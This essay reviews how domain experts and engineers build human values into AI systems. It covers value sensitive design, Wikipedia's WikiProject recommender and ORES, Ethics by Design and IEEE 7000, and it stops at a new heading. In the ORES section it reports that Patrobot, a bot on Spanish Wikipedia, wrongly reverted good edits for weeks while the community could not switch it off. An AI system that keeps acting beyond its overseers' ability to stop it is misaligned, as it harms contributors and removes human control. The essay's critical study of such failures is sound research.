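# How domain experts and technical teams design AI systems that reflect human values

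## What do domain experts know that a technical team needs?

Expert-led design of artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of methods by which people who practise a profession help engineers decide how a system should behave. It matters most when the system does work that used to require professional judgement, such as sorting patients' messages by urgency, searching statutes for a law office or marking school essays. Someone has to decide how long a worried patient can wait, or whether a struggling pupil should hear about every mistake at once. Nurses and teachers make such decisions every day and have norms for them. Engineers mostly don't, but they end up deciding anyway because the software has to do something with each message or essay.

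Domain experts, such as nurses, lawyers and teachers, have training and practical experience in the field where the system will be used. The technical team is the engineers, data scientists and researchers who build, train and test the system.

### Values and value alignment

A value is something a person or group considers important in life, such as autonomy, privacy or fairness. Values are vaguer than the things engineers normally specify. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026) found that papers use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably, and they suggest keeping the terms separate. They treat a value as general, a goal as the value applied to a particular situation, and a preference as a ranking of the options based on both. For example, a nurse who values privacy may have the goal of keeping a diagnosis from a patient's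 family, and so prefer a phone call to a letter. An engineer who records only the preference may not realise that the reason for it is privacy.

*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024), a review of more than 400 papers, lists the problems with designing AI systems around simpler targets than values. A system that does exactly what people instruct will miss whatever they forgot to mention. If it does what they intend, they may intend something harmful or misinformed. If it follows the preferences their behaviour reveals, it may harm them, because people often prefer things that hurt them. This makes values the best target available, though they are vague and leave open which values to choose and who chooses them.

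McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as a continuing process of identifying, operationalising and calibrating values. Suppose a hospital wants software that drafts replies to patients' messages. The team first identifies the values involved. Perhaps patients want to make their own decisions, and nurses want nobody with chest pain to wait. The team then operationalises those values by building them into the software's behaviour, so that a draft lays out the options without choosing one and any message that mentions chest pain goes straight to a nurse. Once the software is running, the team calibrates it by checking whether patients feel that they had a choice and correcting the software if they don't. The team may also need to return to an earlier step. For example, trying to write the chest-pain rule may show that the team never understood what the nurses were worried about.

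This definition comes from a literature review. McKinlay and colleagues searched for computer-science papers on alignment published up to November 2023, labelled passages by topic in the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of 172 of them, and read 85 in full. One person did all the labelling. The review describes what computer scientists had written, and provides no evidence that following the three steps produces a better system. It does show gaps in the literature. Most of the work concerned the technical problem of getting a system to learn a reward, and much less dealt with which values to choose. Calibration was neglected. Most evaluations relied on simulations or proofs and involved few people. Papers that discussed whose values count mainly meant those of developers and users. A nurse who uses the tool counts as a user, but that category doesn't distinguish her nursing knowledge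 from what any other user knows.

### Who counts as a domain expert

Several other people may sit at the same table, and teams sometimes treat them as substitutes for one another.

An ethicist has studied arguments about right and wrong that apply in any field, and can warn a team that a system built to maximise total benefit may sacrifice individuals. According to an earlier review quoted by McKinlay and colleagues, when philosophers and computer scientists work apart, the philosophers produce theories too abstract to implement and the computer scientists implement faulty readings of them. A domain expert usually knows less ethical theory than an ethicist, but she knows which questions her profession has settled, which it still argues about, and what people do in practice when two of its rules conflict.

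A paid annotator labels data, for example by reading a thousand messages and marking each one urgent or not. An annotator can be a domain expert, but the job doesn't require it. Teams also confuse the two roles when they hire experts and then use them as annotators. In *What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith (2024) reviewed 112 papers that mention experts and describe building a machine-learning system. The papers often left "expert" undefined, rarely sought knowledge outside formal education and professional certification, and tended to use experts for what the review calls textbook knowledge, which can be recorded as labels. Díaz and Smith searched only titles, so they missed papers that consulted experts but didn't say so in the title. Still, if the pattern is at all general, much of the expertise that teams pay for never informs the decisions it could improve.

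A stakeholder is anyone who uses the system (a direct stakeholder) or is affected by it without using it (an indirect stakeholder). The nurse who edits the hospital's drafts is both a domain expert and a direct stakeholder. A patient who receives the reply is an indirect stakeholder and usually not a domain expert, although he knows what the illness is like and the nurse may not. Díaz and Smith note that some machine-learning papers also call that kind of knowledge expertise. Using the word more narrowly stops a team from assuming that a lawyer who represents survivors of violence can answer as a survivor.

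Díaz and Smith argue that experts consulted for objective input still bring the values of their own professional community, and that different communities can label the same material differently. A team therefore needs a way to handle disagreement among experts.

Technical teams seem to know that they lack domain knowledge. *Facilitating Knowledge Sharing from Domain Experts to Data Scientists* (2021) reports interviews with four data scientists who built language software, all of whom often needed help from domain experts. They had difficulty getting explanations, and they were also unsure how to connect what the experts told them to a model's specification. The sample is tiny, but the complaint is specific and easy to believe.

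### Where values enter when a team builds a system

Building an AI system roughly means choosing an objective, gathering data, and then training, testing and releasing the system. Each step involves a choice about values that can be mistaken for a technical detail.

The objective is whatever the team sets out to improve. The hospital might measure the minutes that staff save per message, or the share of patients who understand the answer they get. Both are reasonable measures, but a system that does well on one may do badly on the other. McKinlay and colleagues give the example of a social-media recommender that shows users whatever they find entertaining, which suits them until they decide they would rather protect their mental health.

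Then the team gathers data, typically past cases with the right answer attached. What counts as right depends on who supplied the answers. If the hospital uses old replies from one clinic, that clinic's habits become the standard, including any habit of being brisk with people who write badly. Díaz and Smith point out that machine-learning papers sometimes treat "gold standard" labels as expert without specifying who the annotators were.

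Training fits the software to the examples, and the team has to decide how bad each kind of error is. If missing an urgent message is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, and the chance that a message is urgent is *p*, then leaving it in the queue has an expected harm of *k* × *p*, and flagging it has an expected harm of 1 − *p*. Flagging does less expected harm whenever *p* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). With *k* = 1, the system flags only messages that are more likely urgent than not, and with *k* = 99, it flags any message with more than a 1% chance of being urgent. An engineer who gives both errors equal weight has picked *k* = 1, which probably no nurse would do. But a nurse also knows what happens to a ward that gets an alarm every four minutes, so she wouldn't set *k* extremely high.

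Testers have to decide which failures matter. A score averaged over all messages can look excellent even if the system fails nearly everyone who writes in a second language. NIST, the US standards institute, advises in its AI Risk Management Framework that subject-matter experts can help evaluate test findings and fit the tests to the conditions in which the system will operate. NIST also wants experts involved before testing. The framework's *Appendix A*, which describes who does what, lists domain experts alongside data scientists among the people who design a system.

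Releasing an AI system means deciding who may use it, for what, and how much misalignment the people it affects must tolerate. McKinlay and colleagues contrast an art generator whose pictures some users find dull with a system that steers one group towards harsher jail sentences. The art generator doesn't need to suit every taste. Deciding how much misalignment is tolerable between those two cases is a value judgement, and teams tend to make it by default when they set a release date.

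### Language models and training from human feedback

Many current systems in these fields use a language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or word fragment. It produces sentences and answers by repeating this prediction. A model trained only to predict text may give answers that are false or don't suit the person asking, so developers train it further.

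One common form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People look at two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second program learns from many such choices to predict which answer people would pick, and scores each new answer. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. McKinlay and colleagues explain that this method is attractive because people find it easier to express a preference than to spell out a goal.

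When a model is trained on raters' choices, the results depend on what the raters know. Suppose one draft reply to a patient is warm and clear but leaves out a dangerous drug interaction, and the other is clumsy but mentions it. A rater without clinical training may well choose the first, while a pharmacist would choose the second. Including enough pharmacists among the raters changes the scores, but the training data still won't include their reasons unless the team collects them separately.

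### One value in two fields

A general list of values can't replace domain experts, because a value like "autonomy" requires different things in different settings.

Showkat and Baumer (2022), in *It's Like the Value System in the Loop*, use a standard definition of autonomy as people's ability to decide, plan and act in ways that they believe will serve their own goals and values. In a newsroom, this means editorial freedom. The editor decides what her reporters have established and what the paper prints, and software that blocks a sentence takes that decision from her. In medicine, professional ethics puts the most weight on the autonomy of the patient, who has a say over treatment and may refuse it against advice. If a team learned about autonomy from journalists, built an override button for the professional, and sold the product to a hospital, the requirements document could say that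 the system respects autonomy even though the button gave control only to the doctor and none to the patient.

Showkat and Baumer expect autonomy to take a different form for healthcare practitioners, but they didn't study any. There is a slight hint of this difference in how language models behave. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) reports forced-choice tests of how models rank values, in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 64.3% for "self-direction" overall and 72.8% in healthcare cases. The paper attributes the increase to the central place of patient autonomy. That may be right, but the score alone doesn't show whether the self-direction was the patient's or the doctor's, and the score for hedonism also rose in those cases, from 28.2% to 49.4%. These results come from one model and are weak evidence of what clinicians mean by autonomy.

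Liscio and colleagues (2022) provide better support for working from context. They developed a method, Axies, for listing the values that matter in one particular setting. Its lists were more specific than general lists and better suited to labelling texts by the values they express.

### What journalists and lawyers expect of automated text tools

In their own study, Showkat and Baumer questioned a small group of experts in depth. They had already interviewed nine people at two US non-profits, an investigative newsroom and a legal research group. In the summer of 2020 they brought back four of the journalists and four of the attorneys for online workshops, one for each profession. Using a method called design fiction, the researchers made up products, with advertisements and customer testimonials, and asked what it would be like to live with them. DocSelfSorter classified documents with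 "no manual human intervention required", and VeriFact checked facts automatically. Another product rebuilt courtroom events in virtual reality, and a piece of jewellery monitored whether its wearer was being compassionate (for the attorneys) or transparent (for the journalists).

The researchers sorted the reactions under five values: autonomy, freedom from bias, privacy, trust and human welfare. The list itself is not very informative, because all five come from value sensitive design, an established method for building values into technology, which the researchers used to analyse the transcripts. They take the match with earlier work as a reason for confidence, but it is partly a result of using that framework.

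One attorney described classifying state laws by terms such as "force" and "consent". A statute's wording often didn't settle what the law was, so her team had to read it together with court decisions and jury instructions, state by state. A classifier trained on the statutes alone would give wrong answers even if the data were clean. A journalist recalled a model meant to forecast whether bills would pass, trained on documents from every stage of the process. It was useless in real time, presumably because the later documents don't exist yet when a reporter wants the forecast. Both examples are about accuracy as much as values, and the two are hard to separate in practice.

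The experts also thought about who else might use a tool, and they raised risks that the product descriptions didn't mention. VeriFact was meant to help lawyers check their own reports, but the attorneys imagined a judge using it to skip their arguments, and one called it "an incredibly dangerous tool". They also noticed that the virtual courtroom might show a defendant the inside of a survivor's home.

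Both groups wanted some automation, but not full automation. A news editor said she might run VeriFact as a backup, but would still check everything by hand and would overrule it if she was satisfied with her own facts. The attorneys wanted to be able to confirm or reject what a system suggested. One journalist said that having a human in the loop means having "the value system in the loop", the source of the paper's title. Schofield, Wu and colleagues studied domain experts who use software to find topics in large collections of text. *My Very Subjective Human Interpretation*, their paper on the study, also doubts that automation is a useful goal for such tools.

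The finding comes from eight people at two non-profits, who can't speak for all of journalism or law. A newsroom under commercial pressure, for example, might welcome more automation. The researchers also designed the products to provoke, and wrote the line about no human intervention themselves, so some of the resistance was a response to that provocation. The attorneys also raised job security, which is a fair concern but a different one from whether the tool serves justice. The workshops show that experts can name harms and hidden steps that a product description leaves out, but nobody built a system on the experts' advice, so we don't know whether it would have turned out better. Many of the attorneys' worries were on behalf of survivors and defendants, but the researchers didn't recruit either group. They recommend that later studies ask such people directly.

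## What does value sensitive design ask a team to do?

The attorneys and journalists in Showkat and Baumer's workshops named many possible harms, but nobody went on to build a system with those harms in mind. Value sensitive design is a method for doing so. Batya Friedman of the University of Washington and her colleagues have been developing it since the mid-1990s. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) mentions projects on subjects as different as browser privacy and implantable medical devices.

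*Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, describes a method in which a team carries out three kinds of investigation: conceptual (working out who and what is at stake), empirical (finding out what the people involved think and do) and technical (examining or building the software). The team repeats them, because what it learns in one often changes the others. It can start from a value, a technology or a setting. The hospital that wants software to draft replies to patients would start from the setting. It would list the groups affected, write down what each stands to gain or lose, and ask which value lies behind each gain or loss.

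### The three investigations

Designers and researchers do the conceptual investigation, mostly by reading and arguing. They produce a list of direct and indirect stakeholders, a working definition of each value and a list of conflicts between values. Almost anyone might count as an indirect stakeholder of some systems, so Friedman and colleagues advise giving priority to people the system affects strongly and to large groups it affects somewhat. They also offer a list of 13 values that software often affects, from privacy to calmness, for teams that don't know where to begin.

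How a team defines a value affects what it checks. A US report on computer security used "trust" for systems that perform as expected. Friedman and colleagues use it for a relationship in which one person is vulnerable to another and believes the other means no harm. The hospital's team would check that the software never loses a message if it used the first definition, and would also ask whether patients believe a nurse reads what they write if it used the second.

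A domain expert can supply such definitions, though in the early projects the expertise often came from documents. One team wanted web browsers to get users' informed consent before storing cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a returning visitor. The team drew on the Belmont Report, a US statement of ethical rules for research on human subjects, and other literature to derive five criteria for consent: the site discloses the benefits and harms, and the user understands them, is not coerced, is competent to decide, and has a clear chance to refuse.

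The empirical investigation requires people who can interview, observe and run surveys or experiments. It produces evidence about how stakeholders understand a value, which values they put first, and whether they do what they say they do. Friedman and colleagues recommend asking about a concrete situation, because people often can't explain a concept like trust directly, and then asking "why?" more than once. They give the example of an older person who dislikes a home video system. Asked why, she might say that she doesn't mind her family knowing she has visitors, but doesn't want them to know who the visitors are. A second "why?" might bring out that she has a new friend and considers it none of her family's business. The domain expert is usually one of the people interviewed, and can also tell the interviewers whether the situation they ask about ever comes up.

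The empirical investigation must also include people who will never use the system. In one project, a camera filmed a plaza and a large screen showed the live view to workers in an office. The team wanted to know whether the view benefited the workers. During the conceptual investigation, it had noticed that people crossing the plaza would appear on the screen without knowing it, so it also surveyed 750 people in the plaza and interviewed 30 at length. More women than men objected to the camera. Men in the plaza also worried more about it than men who had enjoyed the view in the office.

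Engineers do the technical investigation. They may analyse how existing software helps or hinders a value, or build something new to support it. One engineer built a notification service for office teams in which a person's wish for privacy overrode her colleagues' wish to know what she was doing. Later designers often use value hierarchies to turn a value into design requirements step by step. A domain expert can test whether the result does what she meant. In the hospital, she might notice that a "send to nurse" rule sends messages to an inbox that nobody reads at weekends.

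The cookies project shows why a team repeats the investigations. The team used its five criteria to examine five years of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, and found that in 1999 both still accepted all cookies by default. It then redesigned Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape, to list each new cookie in a coloured sidebar where users could inspect it. During testing, the team recognised a problem that its definition of consent had not covered. People who face constant requests for consent stop reading them and click by rote. A nurse used to constant alarms on a ward could probably have pointed this out at the start. The team added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction.

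Value sensitive design classifies people by how a system affects them and has no separate role for domain experts, so a team using it can overlook professional knowledge. A planner who uses city-planning software is a direct stakeholder, and also an indirect one if she lives in the city. A hospital team could follow the method faithfully and interview its nurses about what they want from the software, but never ask them what caring for patients requires.

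### Applying the method to machine learning

The early projects mostly dealt with what software displays and what it lets people do. In a system that learns from data, many of the important choices lie in the algorithm, where users can't see them. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Value-Sensitive Algorithm Design*, adapted the method to this case. Their version has five steps:

1. Find out what stakeholders value and where their interests conflict.
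2. Choose algorithms on that basis and build prototypes.
3. Agree with the community on how to test them.
4. Release the prototypes and revise them as feedback arrives.
5. Evaluate whether stakeholders accept the system, whether it is accurate and what it does to the community.

They contrast this with the usual practice of choosing one thing to predict and training a model on past human decisions, which can repeat past mistakes.

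The researchers tried the method on Wikipedia, where volunteers form WikiProjects, groups that look after the articles on a subject such as medicine or military history. Many of these groups were short of members, so the researchers wanted software that would recommend newcomers to invite. They posted questions on the discussion pages of 23 active projects, and 59 members of 17 projects replied. These organisers are the closest the study has to domain experts, since they know the subject, the rules and what makes newcomers stay.

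The replies changed the design. Organisers objected to automatic invitations, and one wrote that the point was not "to coldly spam invites by algorithm". The software therefore only recommended people, with reasons, and the organisers decided whom to invite. Organisers also preferred newcomers with some experience, while Wikipedia as a whole needed to keep complete beginners. The more experienced editors would have crowded out the others in a single list, so the researchers ranked editors with 5 to 99 edits separately from those with 100 to 999.

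They also disagreed with the organisers about who would fit in. Earlier research had found that newcomers do well in a project if they share its interests or already know its members. Some organisers thought only shared interests mattered. The researchers built four algorithms to cover both views. Two matched people by interest, one by counting a newcomer's recent edits to the project's articles and the other by comparing broad subject categories. The other two checked whether the newcomer had written to current members or had edited the same articles as those members.

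The software sent out four batches of recommendations over six months. After the first, organisers complained that it had suggested vandals, so the researchers filtered out anyone with a block, ban or warning. They rewrote the explanations, which had cited research findings and hadn't helped anyone. They also withdrew two algorithms whose logic confused some organisers. They later brought back the one that compared subject categories, but don't mention restoring the one based on messages to members. Here they seem to have given the organisers' view more weight than the earlier evidence. That may have been sensible, since organisers won't use recommendations they don't understand, but it shows that listening to experts can lead a team to remove something that works.

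### Did the recommender work?

Organisers liked the software. Sixteen of them, from 18 projects, used it actively and sent 100 invitations from 385 recommendations. The simplest algorithm, which counted edits to the project's articles, did best, scoring 3.24 out of 5 for fit. Organisers invited 47% of the people it suggested, compared with 16% to 28% for the other three algorithms. They invited experienced and inexperienced newcomers at nearly the same rate (34% and 32%). But these figures measure whether the recommendations matched the judgement of the organisers, who had said in advance that they trusted shared interests, and can't show that this judgement was right.

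The effect on newcomers is a better test. Zhu and colleagues compared each person's edits to the project's articles in the week before and the week after the invitation. These edits fell by 62% among experienced newcomers who received no invitation, but by only 19% among those invited by an organiser. The paper calls this 43-point difference a 43% increase over the baseline, which could be misread as a rise in editing, though both groups edited less. There was no sign that invited editors reduced their editing elsewhere on Wikipedia to compensate.

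Inexperienced newcomers gained nothing measurable from an invitation, although they were the people the wider community most needed to keep. The study also cannot show that the invitations caused the difference among experienced newcomers. Organisers chose whom to invite and could look at each person's history first, so they may have picked people who were going to stay anyway. The researchers found no effect when they sent a standard invitation to a random set of suitable newcomers, which could mean either that the organisers' personal contact helped or that they chose well. Nobody built a second recommender in the usual way for comparison. The case shows that a team can carry out all five steps and produce something people use, but it leaves open how much the steps improved it.

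### What Wikipedia's editors wanted from ORES

The second Wikipedia study looked at an existing system, the Objective Revision Evaluation Service (ORES), which predicted whether an edit was damaging and how good an article was. It went online in 2015 and by 2020 covered Wikipedia in 42 languages. Most editors never dealt with it directly. Other people's tools used its scores, for example to colour suspicious edits in a list of recent changes.

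Smith, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Community in the Loop*, interviewed 16 people: seven editors, two volunteer software developers, two outside researchers, four staff of the Wikimedia Foundation (which runs Wikipedia) and an intern who had helped build ORES. One of the staff was Aaron Halfaker, who created ORES and was also an author of the paper. His co-authors kept him out of analyzing and writing up the results, and posted a draft on a Wikipedia forum for comment. Smith, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it is still awkward for the creator of a system to be both one of the people judging it and an author of the study.

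The researchers expected different groups to want different things. Instead they found five values that all the groups shared:

- The system should reduce the work of maintaining Wikipedia, by pointing reviewers to the edits that most need attention.
- People should have the final say, including the power to stop a bot.
- Tools should suit different ways of working. Huggle, a program for finding bad edits, had no button for fixing an article, so reviewers often deleted an edit that was almost good.
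- The system should encourage newcomers and under-represented groups. If an algorithm undoes someone's edit, she should know that, and know how to reach a human.
- People and algorithms should both have to earn the community's trust.

Halfaker had built in two further values. He wanted anyone to be able to retrieve or recreate a score later, which the system before ORES didn't allow. He also wanted outsiders to experiment with the scores in their own tools.

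Agreement among 16 people is weaker evidence than it sounds, because hardly any of them were newcomers to Wikipedia. Smith and colleagues say that newcomers were hard to recruit, and anyone who had left after an algorithm undid her first edits was unlikely to answer. The editors said that tools with a human reviewer should flag more edits, even if many of the flags were wrong. A wrong flag takes a reviewer a few seconds, but it may lead a reviewer in a hurry to delete a newcomer's good edit. More newcomers in the sample might have raised this problem.

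### When the shared values conflict

The groups agreed, but their values still conflicted. The worst case came from Halfaker's wish for experiments. A developer on Spanish Wikipedia wrote Patrobot, which undid any edit that ORES rated as more likely vandalism than not. At that setting, three-quarters of the edits it undid were fine. It ran for weeks, and the community couldn't turn it off. Setting a threshold by weighing harms, as in the hospital's rule for urgent messages, assumes that a score of 0.5 means a 50% chance, which evidently wasn't true of the ORES scores.

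Reducing work also conflicted with encouraging newcomers. Tools can undo a bad edit within seconds, which saves effort but feels hostile to someone who meant well. One developer suggested leaving well-meant mistakes up for a while, since a syntax error that stays for an hour or even a day does little damage. People who wrote new articles had the opposite problem and could wait months for a review.

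Halfaker also gave up some accuracy by keeping past warnings against an editor out of the model, because he didn't want to judge people by their "rap sheets". He estimated that this nearly doubled reviewers' work, and it still bothered him. The model used whether an editor had an account and how experienced she was, so it could still become biased against newcomers as a class. He also worried that people like himself had too much control over ORES, when most editors couldn't adjust an algorithm at all.

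Smith and colleagues make 25 recommendations and sort the remedies into three levels. At the model level, tool developers could ask for the version that suits their purpose, such as one that wrongly flags as few newcomers as possible while keeping the overall error below 10%. (The paper's examples seem to swap the two kinds of error. It recommends minimising missed vandalism for a fully automatic bot, which is roughly how Patrobot went wrong.) At the interface level, a display could show reviewers how the model reaches its predictions and where it tends to fail. At the work process level, a bot could undo only near-certain vandalism, people could review the doubtful cases, and a separate tool could then pick out well-meaning newcomers for help.

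In 2023 the Wikimedia Foundation began moving ORES's users to Lift Wing, a newer service for running machine-learning models, and it has since retired ORES. This change of infrastructure is not evidence about the quality of the recommendations.

### How teams use the method in practice

*Twenty years of value sensitive design* (Winkler and Spiekermann-Hoff, 2018) reviews how projects carry out the method. Not every project completes all three investigations. The cookies team and the team behind the WikiProjects recommender did, but the ORES researchers conducted interviews and made recommendations without building what they recommended. Others have used the approach to study how San Francisco assigned pupils to schools.

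A team can also stop after the conceptual investigation. Chen and Zhu (2019), in *Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design*, did this with a tool from Northwestern University that draws a class's online discussion as a network. They noticed that the drawing placed quiet students at the edge, where classmates could pick them out, and suggested letting students hide their names. They also asked why only instructors could filter posts by topic. These are good points, and finding them took little work. But they came from the researchers' own knowledge of similar classes. Nobody asked students whether they minded being at the edge, or instructors whether hidden names would stop them helping someone who had gone silent. Chen and Zhu call this the "lite" version and describe their design ideas as tentative, which seems right.

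A larger problem may be that designers don't control enough of the design. Donia and Shaw (2021), in *Ethics and Values in Design*, reviewed 18 approaches that put ethics first, along with 13 critiques of them. They classified each by the strength of its moral claims and how much power it assumed designers have. None of the approaches, and only one of the critiques, assumed that designers have little power. Yet even if a nurse and an engineer agree that every message about chest pain should go to a nurse, a manager can decline to pay for the nurse. Friedman and colleagues accept that values conflict with money and power. They answer that a worked-out alternative gives people an argument against anyone who claims that only one design is reasonable. That helps in a public dispute over a technical standard, but probably less inside a company.

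### Preferences and moral values

The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits has objected that value sensitive design confuses what people prefer with what is morally valuable. The definition of a value as whatever people consider important in life is open to this objection because it includes morning tea, one of Friedman and colleagues' examples. They say the method emphasises values with moral weight, and they warn against deriving what ought to be from what is. But they leave each team to decide whether a moral value such as privacy should outrank a matter of taste.

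The Wikipedia work suggests that the confusion happens in practice. Zhu and colleagues say they use "value" interchangeably with motivations, perspectives, needs and interests. One of their rules was to drop any design option that some stakeholders strongly objected to. In their case, this kept humans in charge of invitations, which was harmless. But the same rule would let a hospital's doctors veto a feature that told patients about their right to a second opinion, if the doctors strongly objected to it.

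UrbanSim, an early project that simulates how a city will grow under different transport and land-use policies, offers a partial answer. Its team separated the values the software had to support regardless of anyone's opinion (fairness, accountability and democracy) from values that particular residents held, such as cheap housing or room for business. Residents could choose which results to look at, but nobody could vote to bias the simulation. To treat walking fairly alongside driving, the team had to make the model work on a much finer map. Separating the two kinds of values stops a strong preference from overruling a right, but somebody still has to choose the protected values, and in UrbanSim the research team did. In a hospital, the ethics of the professions involved would be a more defensible source, and a nurse or doctor could explain what those ethics require.

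### The missing ethical theory

Critics also complain that the method isn't based on an ethical theory. Friedman and colleagues mention three traditions, which judge actions by duties, by consequences or by good character, but don't choose among them. Brey (2009) places value sensitive design within computer science rather than ethics, which would make the omission less surprising. The lack of a theory is still a problem when two values conflict. Suppose the hospital could scan every message, including those about bills, for signs that the writer may be suicidal. Someone who looks at consequences may well approve, while someone who thinks patients have a right not to be watched may refuse, however many lives the scan might save. Under the method, the team treats the conflict as a constraint on the design and discusses it with stakeholders, which may produce a compromise but doesn't settle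 who is right.

Care-centred value sensitive design fills the gap with the ethics of care, which judges care by whether the carer notices a need, takes responsibility for it, meets it competently and attends to how the patient responds. The robot ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe developed the approach for robots in hospitals and nursing homes. A team designing a robot to lift patients would ask what happens to each of these parts of care when the nurse no longer does the lifting. The nurse may, for instance, lose a chance to notice that the patient is in pain. This gives nurses' knowledge a definite place in the design. The approach wouldn't transfer easily to a court, where impartiality matters more than attentiveness, and people who reject the ethics of care have a reason to reject designs based on it.

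### Systems that change after release

A third complaint is that the method suits products that don't change after release, whereas an AI system may behave differently after it is retrained or when its users change. This is only partly fair. Friedman and colleagues say that new values and conflicts often emerge once a system is in use, and advise building software that is easy to alter. Zhu and colleagues made revision after release one of their five steps. But both groups assume that people change a system deliberately. If the hospital retrains its software on last year's replies, the drafts may become brisker without anyone having decided that they should.

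Steven Umbrello and Ibo van de Poel, two philosophers of technology, have adapted value sensitive design to AI. They add design norms specific to AI and extend the process over the system's whole life, so that the team keeps monitoring for unforeseen effects on values and redesigns the system when it finds them. At the hospital, nurses would need time set aside to keep reading a sample of drafts long after the launch, and someone would need the authority to act on what they find. Editors on Spanish Wikipedia could see for weeks that Patrobot was undoing good work, but they had no way to switch it off.

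## What do engineering standards and official guidance prescribe?

Value sensitive design gives a team things to investigate, but no fixed order of work or list of records to keep. In *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, Spiekermann and Winkler (2022) complain that after more than 200 case studies, value sensitive design still has no process that a company could follow consistently. They want a written record that links each value to the features that serve it. Such a record might have shown, before Patrobot ran, that editors could not switch it off.

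Engineers already follow written processes for reliability and security, and two newer ones cover ethics. Ethics by Design came out of EU-funded research projects. IEEE 7000 is a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body.

### Ethics by Design

*Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (Dainow and Brey, 2021) starts from six principles for all AI systems: human agency, privacy, fairness, well-being, transparency and accountability. These come from international guidelines, so a team doesn't have to choose its own. Most engineers have no training in ethical analysis, so the approach aims to give them definite tasks instead of asking them to philosophise.

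Each principle leads to requirements, and the requirements lead to tasks in six phases of development:

1. **Objectives.** The team checks the purpose of the system against the principles, and abandons the project if the two are fundamentally incompatible.
2. **Requirements.** It assesses the ethical risks and writes a plan that says who will do what about them.
3. **High-level design.** It works out how the system will explain its decisions, log them and let people override them.
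4. **Data.** It assumes that all data is "biased, skewed or incomplete until proven otherwise", tests it and documents any correction.
5. **Construction.** It checks the algorithm for bias and records where the data came from.
6. **Testing.** It treats a failed ethical requirement as seriously as a bug.

Transparency, for example, requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. The team writes this into the specification, then checks the design for anything a user could mistake for a person. It then builds a notice and tests whether users understand it. Dainow and Brey point out that labelling something a chatbot doesn't help people who have never heard the word.

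Some requirements matter more for some systems than for others. Software that approves loans must be able to provide a reason for each decision, which is less important for software that books appointments.

Dainow and Brey recommend that an ethicist, if one is available, help assess the objectives, and that the team consult stakeholders at the start and again during testing. They give domain experts no separate role. In their approach, the standard tasks should catch routine issues, such as biased data, while unusual issues call for an ethicist. A nurse's knowledge doesn't fit this division well. She knows from routine work that a message about chest pain can't wait, but a task list written for every kind of AI can't include that, and an ethicist may not think of it.

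The main official use of Ethics by Design is in Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme. Applicants whose projects raise ethical issues must complete a self-assessment describing the issues and how they plan to address them. The European Commission's *How to complete your ethics self-assessment* (2021) recommends Ethics by Design for highly innovative work. In the guide's section on AI, the Commission requires an ethically focused approach, but Dainow and Brey's version is optional, and their document carries a notice that it isn't official EU guidance. However, the self-assessment becomes part of the grant agreement and can create obligations that the funder may later audit, so a team that promises to follow Ethics by Design may have to show that it did.

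### IEEE 7000 and value-based engineering

Sarah Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote IEEE 7000 between 2016 and 2021. In Technology and Society, an IEEE magazine, she recalls writing the first draft in the summer of 2017. She started from an existing systems engineering standard because the new one had to fit the way engineers already work. She also wanted ethical and functional requirements to end up in the same product plan. The underlying method is value-based engineering, which Spiekermann and Winkler (2020), in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, trace to software engineering, value sensitive design and participatory design, and especially to material value-ethics, a school of philosophy that holds that people sense values through feeling.

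Unlike Ethics by Design, the process starts without a list of values. Spiekermann and Winkler think lists stop people from noticing what matters in a particular setting. They describe students who analysed a system for tracking older customers in a fashion shop. One group read a list of values that included privacy, and named privacy as the main ethical challenge. Another group skipped the list and talked to customers in the shop, who cared most about getting help quickly. The example is a good argument for visiting the shop but a weak one against lists, because only the group without a list went there.

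The team first works out what the system would do, where, and for whom. It then asks a broad group of stakeholders three questions, each taken from a tradition in moral philosophy. What good or harm would the system do if people used it on a large scale? What would it do to the character of the people it affects? Which of the principles that team members would want society to keep does it affect? If the local culture has its own ethical tradition, the team can add a question based on it.

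The answers produce a long list, which the team groups under core values. Privacy might be a core value, with informed consent as one of its "value qualities", the specific forms it takes in the system. Stakeholders rarely mention every quality, so the team fills the gaps from law and philosophy. Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values. Their criteria include whether the system is good for society, whether it uses people merely as a means, and whether it fits existing ethical guidelines. Spiekermann and Winkler say this avoids trading one value off against another, but the ranking decides what engineers build first, which comes close to a trade-off.

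Next, the team turns each value quality into an ethical value requirement, which may be technical or organisational. For informed consent, the team might require that users can find the relevant information instantly and that a layperson can understand it. If the shop's app has a button for calling staff, an organisational requirement would be that the shop has enough staff to answer.

In a risk analysis, the team identifies what could stop it from meeting each technical requirement (a "threat") and designs a feature to prevent that (a "control"). For high-risk systems, it also estimates how likely each threat is and how much damage it would do, and records the risk that remains. The team records all of this in a Value Register, which links each core value by number to its qualities, requirements, threats and controls. After release, the team records whether the system upheld the values in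 use, and repeats the analysis if it didn't.

The standard also creates the role of Value Lead. This person guides the team through the process and needs to know moral philosophy and understand system development well, but needn't know a field such as nursing or law. Domain experts take part as stakeholders if the team invites them.

Most of the evidence for the method comes from its developers. In three case studies, participants named an average of 16 to 19 values each. Students who examined a Viennese telemedicine start-up found 54 values it might violate and 63 it might promote. Spiekermann and Winkler also report that the method detects ten times as many harms to values as ordinary development. These figures are counts of ideas and don't show how many of the harms would have happened or how many the resulting system prevented.

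The case studies are more informative about the difficulty of using the method. The chief technology officer of Yoma, a platform run by UNICEF, thought it would change 80 to 85% of how one designs a system, though he said he would use it again. Managers at the telemedicine company had already settled the business purpose and were reluctant to change it. Suppliers must also open their parts of a system to inspection, and many won't.

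### Fairness in a hiring tool

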